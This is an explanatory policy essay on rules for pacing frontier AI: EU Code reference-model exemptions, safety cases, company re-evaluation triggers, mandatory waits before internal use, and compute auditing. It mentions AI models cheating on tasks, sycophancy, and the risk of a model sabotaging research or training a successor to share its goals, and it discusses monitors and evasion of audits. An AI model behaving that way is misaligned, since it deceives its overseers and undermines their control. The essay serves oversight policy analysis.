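A method's good record would count in favour of a particular model only if the developer had followed the method. Outsiders usually cannot check this from the weights, because a model trained with too little noise looks much like one trained with enough. The main evidence would be the company's training logs and code. For ML-KEM, by contrast, NIST planned a programme to test whether a finished product follows the standard, and the testers do not need to know how the manufacturer built it.

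## Rules that reuse evidence or require a wait

The European Union already has a rule for when a developer may rely on evidence about an earlier model, in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that choose to sign it use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The four that always count are loss of human control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

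The earlier model, called a safe reference model, has to meet three conditions:

1. It has been through the Code's full risk assessment, its developer judged the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out qualifies without any of this.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted when the developer built the model itself.
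3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it then passes three tests:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on every relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
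3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

The developer applies these tests to each risk separately, so a new model can qualify as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. Developers must normally bring in independent evaluators as well as run their own tests, but they need not do so for a similarly safe model. The only other exception is for a developer that searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers also need not publish summary reports for similarly safe models.

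### A smaller sibling and a stronger successor

A speaker in FAR.AI's *The EU Code of Practice* imagines a company training large, medium and small versions of a model, called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If Opus passes the full assessment, and Sonnet and Haiku have similar safeguards and score no higher than Opus on any relevant benchmark, the company can probably release the two smaller models without outside evaluators.

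This makes sense for risks that depend on ability. A model that is less capable in biology than a larger model in its family is unlikely to be more help to a terrorist, as long as its safeguards are as good. The approach makes less sense for risks that depend on a model's behaviour. The cheating rates Gray Swan measured differed by more than a factor of two within the Gemini 4 generation. A less capable model may behave worse than a more capable one, and a benchmark of ability would not reveal this. The third test covers behaviour, but only known differences, and a developer that has not measured a model's behaviour may not know of any. The Code calls for a wide safety margin where information is missing, which should encourage a careful developer to measure behaviour.

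A successor that is materially better at the relevant tasks fails the benchmark test even if it behaves well, so its developer has to carry out the full assessment and look for outside evaluators. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of adequate time for most risks and evaluation methods. A company that releases a model every 75 days, Anthropic's median, could fit four weeks of testing into each cycle if it finished training early enough.

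The Code therefore lets evidence carry over to models of equal or lower ability, but not to stronger ones. This limit is sensible because behaviour often changes between releases. It also means the rule helps little when models steadily improve, because each new flagship needs its own full assessment.

The exception for older models weakens the starting point for comparison. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 were both on the market before July 2025, so either could serve as a reference even though no one had assessed it to the Code's standard. A mid-2025 reference can only support models about as capable as itself, so the exception matters less at the frontier than for smaller, cheaper models, which may stay within that limit for some time.

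Small gains could also add up. On a literal reading, a model that qualified as similarly safe might later serve as the reference for another. If each model scored 1% higher than its reference, the twentieth would score 22% higher than the last model evaluated externally, although no single increase looked material. Regulators could prevent this by requiring developers to compare every new model with the last one evaluated externally.

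If a reference model loses its status, for instance because someone discovers a serious fault, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is between a third and a half of the 12 to 17 months that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in service. A fault in the reference is also a strong reason to suspect closely related models, so six months seems too long to leave them without the skipped tests. However, the developer must keep monitoring and reducing risks in the meantime, so it could not ignore the fault until the deadline.

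### Updating a safety case

Software engineers have a more detailed way of deciding which evidence to keep. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They divide one general claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence, such as test results. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Logan Murphy and colleagues, 2025) shows how to maintain such an argument for a set of products that share some parts and differ in others, using a line of medical devices as an example. When engineers change a part, they trace which claims depend on it, then mark the evidence for reuse, rechecking or revision.

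For an AI model, the marks might look like this. "Recheck" means running the old tests again, and "revise" means the developer also needs new tests or a new argument.

| Evidence about the old model | Same weights, new filters | Same base model, new post-training | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it deceives users | Reuse | Recheck | Revise |
| Which jailbreaks it refuses without filters | Reuse | Recheck | Revise |
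| How well the filters stop dangerous answers | Revise | Recheck | Recheck |
| How well the company protects the weights from theft | Reuse | Reuse | Recheck |

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 fits the first column. The company reused its evidence about Mythos 5's behaviour, but Fable's additional filters needed separate tests. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o belongs in the second column. It shows that rechecking is not always enough, since none of the old tests measured sycophancy.

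Tracing also works much better for a medical device than for a neural network. Engineers can usually tell which parts of a conventional program a claim depends on. But post-training can alter any of a model's weights, and a change meant to improve one behaviour may affect others. After any retraining, a developer would have to mark nearly all the evidence about behaviour for rechecking. It could save a lot of work by keeping the structure of the argument, the tests and the list of known faults, but it would still need new results.

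A government could require a convincing safety case before each step in a model's development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, propose something close to this in *How to pace the US frontier*. Their ideal rule would limit the risk a company may create, as estimated by outside assessors. But they warn that risk assessment is subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks disputed judgements would be impossible to avoid, given the current state of the science. Rules that depend on a number or a date leave less room for dispute.

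### When companies test again

The three best-known company frameworks originally set numerical thresholds for when a model needed a new evaluation. They measured progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. The last column shows how long better methods alone would take to trigger an evaluation, using Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a sixfold improvement a year.

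| Framework | Growth in effective compute | Time limit | Months for better methods alone to reach the growth trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold | None | 4.6 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Three months of fine-tuning progress | 12 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | 9.3 |

A growing supply of chips would shorten these periods, but new models come out every two or three months, so a developer could still release several before the growth trigger required a full evaluation. The time limits help prevent this, and OpenAI's version also had a trigger for major algorithmic breakthroughs.

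All three companies later revised their frameworks to rely more on judgement. OpenAI's April 2025 version applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for a further assessment when a model gains meaningful new capabilities or its performance rises materially. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It has recently released Opus models about 60 days apart, so up to three could appear between reports.

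A developer judging whether a change is material can consider things that a compute figure does not reflect, such as new tools or different post-training. But the developer also has a commercial reason to decide that the change is not material. The EU Code combines the two approaches. It requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests at points the developer defines in advance, for example by elapsed time, training compute or the number of people with access.

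Most of these triggers do not specify how long the tests must last. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a legal duty to assess risks whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. He also proposed a minimum wait between completing a model and using it in research on later models.

### A minimum wait before internal use

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, details such a rule. When a developer wants to use a checkpoint, it files a hash of the weights with an auditor. For the next X days, its staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Wang suggests starting X at 10 days and perhaps raising it to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear, such as faults in long projects, in memory, or in large groups of agents working together.

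The hash comes directly from cryptography. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the auditor can check later, without needing a copy of the model, whether the developer tested the same weights it deployed. The wait also gives testers a fixed model to study before anyone depends on it, which they usually don't have.

The rule covers a model family as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small gains since that model eventually add up to a substantial one, so the rule prevents the gradual drift possible under the EU Code. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. Models below a certain level of ability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could approve one named checkpoint early, for instance to respond to a model that was already causing damage.

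Training can continue during the wait. Wang considered blocking it but decided a block would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better methods would also accumulate during the delay and could then produce a sudden jump in ability.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait. Their best guess was that companies should wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Judging by release dates, the newest Opus model Anthropic could have used for research in early December 2026 was Opus 4.6, and four newer ones would have been off limits. Wang wants time for testing, while Lifland and colleagues mainly want to slow the process in which AI speeds up AI development. They also want to delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

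Amodei recommended an initial legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic's own trial wait is 14 days. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. The 14 days include ten working days, half the EU Code's example of adequate testing time.

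### What a wait would achieve

In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, these waits slow AI progress modestly. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and estimates that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Both sets of estimates come from one forecasting model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

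A wait that barely slows progress can still help scrutiny, because it guarantees testers a fixed period with every covered model. In the example built on Bernstein's invented numbers, the chance that a design is breakable starts at 11%. At a steady rate of discovery, it is still 10.9% after 14 days without a break and 8.7% after nine months. But if a machine search that finds half of all flaws found none during the 14 days, the chance would fall to 5.8%. Two weeks of intensive work would reveal more than nine months at the ordinary pace, so the amount of testing matters more than the number of days. A better rule would set a minimum for both and give outsiders access.

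The burden on developers depends partly on how they organise their work. If a developer files a checkpoint every week under a ten-day rule and each one passes its tests, the newest one its staff can use is always between 10 and 17 days old, and nobody has to sit idle. The burden rises steeply with the length of the wait, because a long wait leaves staff working with a model several releases behind the best one.

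Repairs are harder to accommodate. If testers find a fault on day 80 of a 90-day wait, the repaired model has different weights and a different hash, so the wait starts again. A developer might be tempted to leave a minor fault unrepaired. Wang mentions starting the wait at an earlier checkpoint instead, one that is "sufficiently similar / representative" of the final one. Chang and colleagues' results give some support for this, since models with the same base model and slightly different safety training had nearly identical weaknesses. The GPT-4o update, which changed only post-training, is evidence against it. A reasonable compromise would let the wait continue after a small repair if the developer repeated every test, but somebody other than the developer would have to decide which repairs were small.

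### Rivals, secrecy and enforcement

A legal requirement would remove one obstacle to waiting by delaying every US company equally, but it would not bind companies in China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main American advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the research, how much a country can do depends increasingly on its computing power. Parrack acknowledges that the argument could fail if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not. Lifland and colleagues add that a slower American industry would give Chinese companies less advanced models to learn from and weaker methods to steal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United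 States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

These replies are fairly convincing for waits of a few weeks or months, but much weaker for waits as long as the years of study a cipher receives. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

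A wait that applies only to public release could make scrutiny worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* objects to postponing a release unless the company also postpones development and internal use. Otherwise, the company keeps using the model to build successors while outsiders can study only older ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on an index of ability. Brinton's rule would let the public study a model before the company used it to build the next one. But it would also give companies a reason to release models that they would otherwise have held back for safety, so it would work best alongside a period of testing before release.

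Any rule about internal use is hard to enforce. Filing a hash shows which weights the developer tested, but not which weights its computers are running. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that outsiders cannot verify a delay without monitoring how the company uses its computing power, because it could run the forbidden model on unmonitored machines. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the records an auditor would need. The company would log each job's user, time, chips and data, and any model the job ran. Logs of internal model use would also point to any research jobs the model started. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error in the resulting accounts to about 6%, even if a company was trying hard to cheat. But even a small unrecorded share of a very large computing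 budget might be enough to use a new model for research during a required wait.

The same records could also support a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge such caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Waits are better for scrutiny, because a cap might lengthen the average time between models but would not reserve any of that time for testing.

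OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", however long that takes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other measures, partly because developers could game the metric. They point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

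The main weakness of a fixed wait is that months can pass without anyone learning much. Linking the limit to a milestone avoids this, but the milestone would have to be precise enough for outsiders to tell whether a developer had reached it. One such milestone could be that monitors catch 95% of the faults planted by an independent team, although planted faults may be easier to catch than accidental ones. A vague milestone, such as understanding the model "well enough", would let each developer decide for itself when the wait was over.
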